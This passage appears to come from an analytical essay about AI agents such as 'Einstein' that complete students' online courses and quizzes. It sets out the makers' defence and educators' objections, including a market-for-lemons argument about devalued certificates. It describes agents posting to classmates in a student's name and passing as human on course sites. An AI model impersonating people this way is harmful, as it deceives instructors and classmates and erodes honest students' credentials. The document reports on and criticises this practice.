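The evidence is good enough to conclude that students use these agents, beyond the demonstrations on teachers' YouTube channels, but I wouldn't trust any percentage. I would guess that by late 2026 a low single-digit percentage of students had handed a whole course to an agent, and that a much larger share had let one do a quiz, mostly because a quiz requires so little commitment. The evidence above doesn't rule out a figure several times higher among students in fully online courses.

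### The case for Einstein and the case against

Paliwal told 404 Media (*What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*) that when cars replaced carriages, horses became "a lot more free", and that it would be strange for them to demand their old work back. He questioned whether memorising things to perform a task counts as education, and pointed to rising graduate unemployment. He said he had tried to change the university from inside as a teaching assistant and given up, and that the only way left was to confront it with what AI can do. He told Landymore that students already use ChatGPT, Chegg and Course Hero, and that education will have to adapt as it did to calculators and the internet.

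Watkins doesn't believe that Einstein was a protest. He notes that Paliwal had launched several attention-seeking projects in the previous two months, and that the website's switch from doing homework to tutoring looked like panic. Someone committed to a protest would have left the homework version up. The $200 plan also suggests that Einstein wasn't a protest, though Paliwal could have wanted both to make a point and to make money.

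Some of Paliwal's critics accept part of the argument. Matthew Kirschenbaum, who teaches English at the University of Virginia, told 404 Media that universities had largely adopted a model in which students pay tuition and receive a credential, and that an agent can now carry out that transaction for them. A column in Inside Higher Ed, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), calls this a "demand-side" problem and describes Einstein's main innovation, if it worked, as saving students from cutting and pasting. NeuroDojo (2026), an educator's blog, expresses sympathy for the likely customers, including students who find a compulsory course pointless and those going through a difficult time who would lose their financial aid if they failed.

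Eldorado Ignition gave a narrower defence, telling a Korean newspaper that students memorise material for tests and then forget it, that most repetitive assignments take hours and teach little, and that many students already used AI for them. It also said the student had final responsibility.

The busywork argument is weak because the product doesn't separate busywork from other assignments. The unlimited plan covers the pointless discussion post and also the lab report that a future nurse needed to write, and a tired student is badly placed to judge which work matters. The claim about responsibility is partly true, since universities do punish the student. But English law also puts responsibility on the seller, and the claim is less persuasive from a company that advertised the cheating.

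The calculator comparison fails because a calculator does one step of a problem that the student has understood well enough to type in, while Einstein was also supposed to reply to classmates in the student's name. Mills, who began testing agents in Canvas in 2025, calls this academic fraud, less because the cheater fails to learn than because other people online assume they are talking to people. Karen Costa, who has taught online for 20 years, told The New York Times that she had wondered whether she was only interacting with robots.

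Mills is most worried about students who can't come to campus because they work full time or have children. If nobody trusts online courses, those students lose the qualification they were working for. This is the market for lemons again, with degrees in place of used cars. Suppose an online certificate is worth $2,000 a year to an employer if the student did the work, and nothing if the student used an agent. If a quarter of certificates come from students who used agents and the employer can't tell which, every certificate is worth $1,500. The honest students have each lost $500 a year because of a product they never used. Paliwal's argument about freedom doesn't address this loss, because it treats the decision to use Einstein as affecting only the person who makes it.

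The makers and the educators therefore disagree less about whether some coursework is worthless than about who should bear the burden of finding out. I think Mills has the stronger argument, because a university can drop a pointless assignment without anyone cheating on it first, although Paliwal is right that universities have been slow to do so.

Mills compares stopping agents to cybersecurity, a job that never finishes, and wants AI companies to build ways of telling bots from people. Rawveg reports that AI companies have declined educators' requests to make agents identify themselves on course sites, and Perplexity told The New York Times that doing so would endanger students' privacy and security. If the large companies did agree, small sellers could charge for agents that don't identify themselves. Some students who now use a free browser would pay an unfamiliar company and give it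 their login, but probably far fewer than use the free browser now. Damien Williams of the University of North Carolina called sharing a login "extremely dangerous" in Einstein's case.

Watkins seems to have grown more worried over the year. In February he thought agents like Einstein were too erratic and too niche to matter much for now, and called them "nuisance tech". By November he was warning that anyone could build one. Dawson, who had shown that a three-hour workshop makes markers much better at spotting bought essays, wrote on LinkedIn that same day that he was uncertain whether universities could block services like Silent Student.
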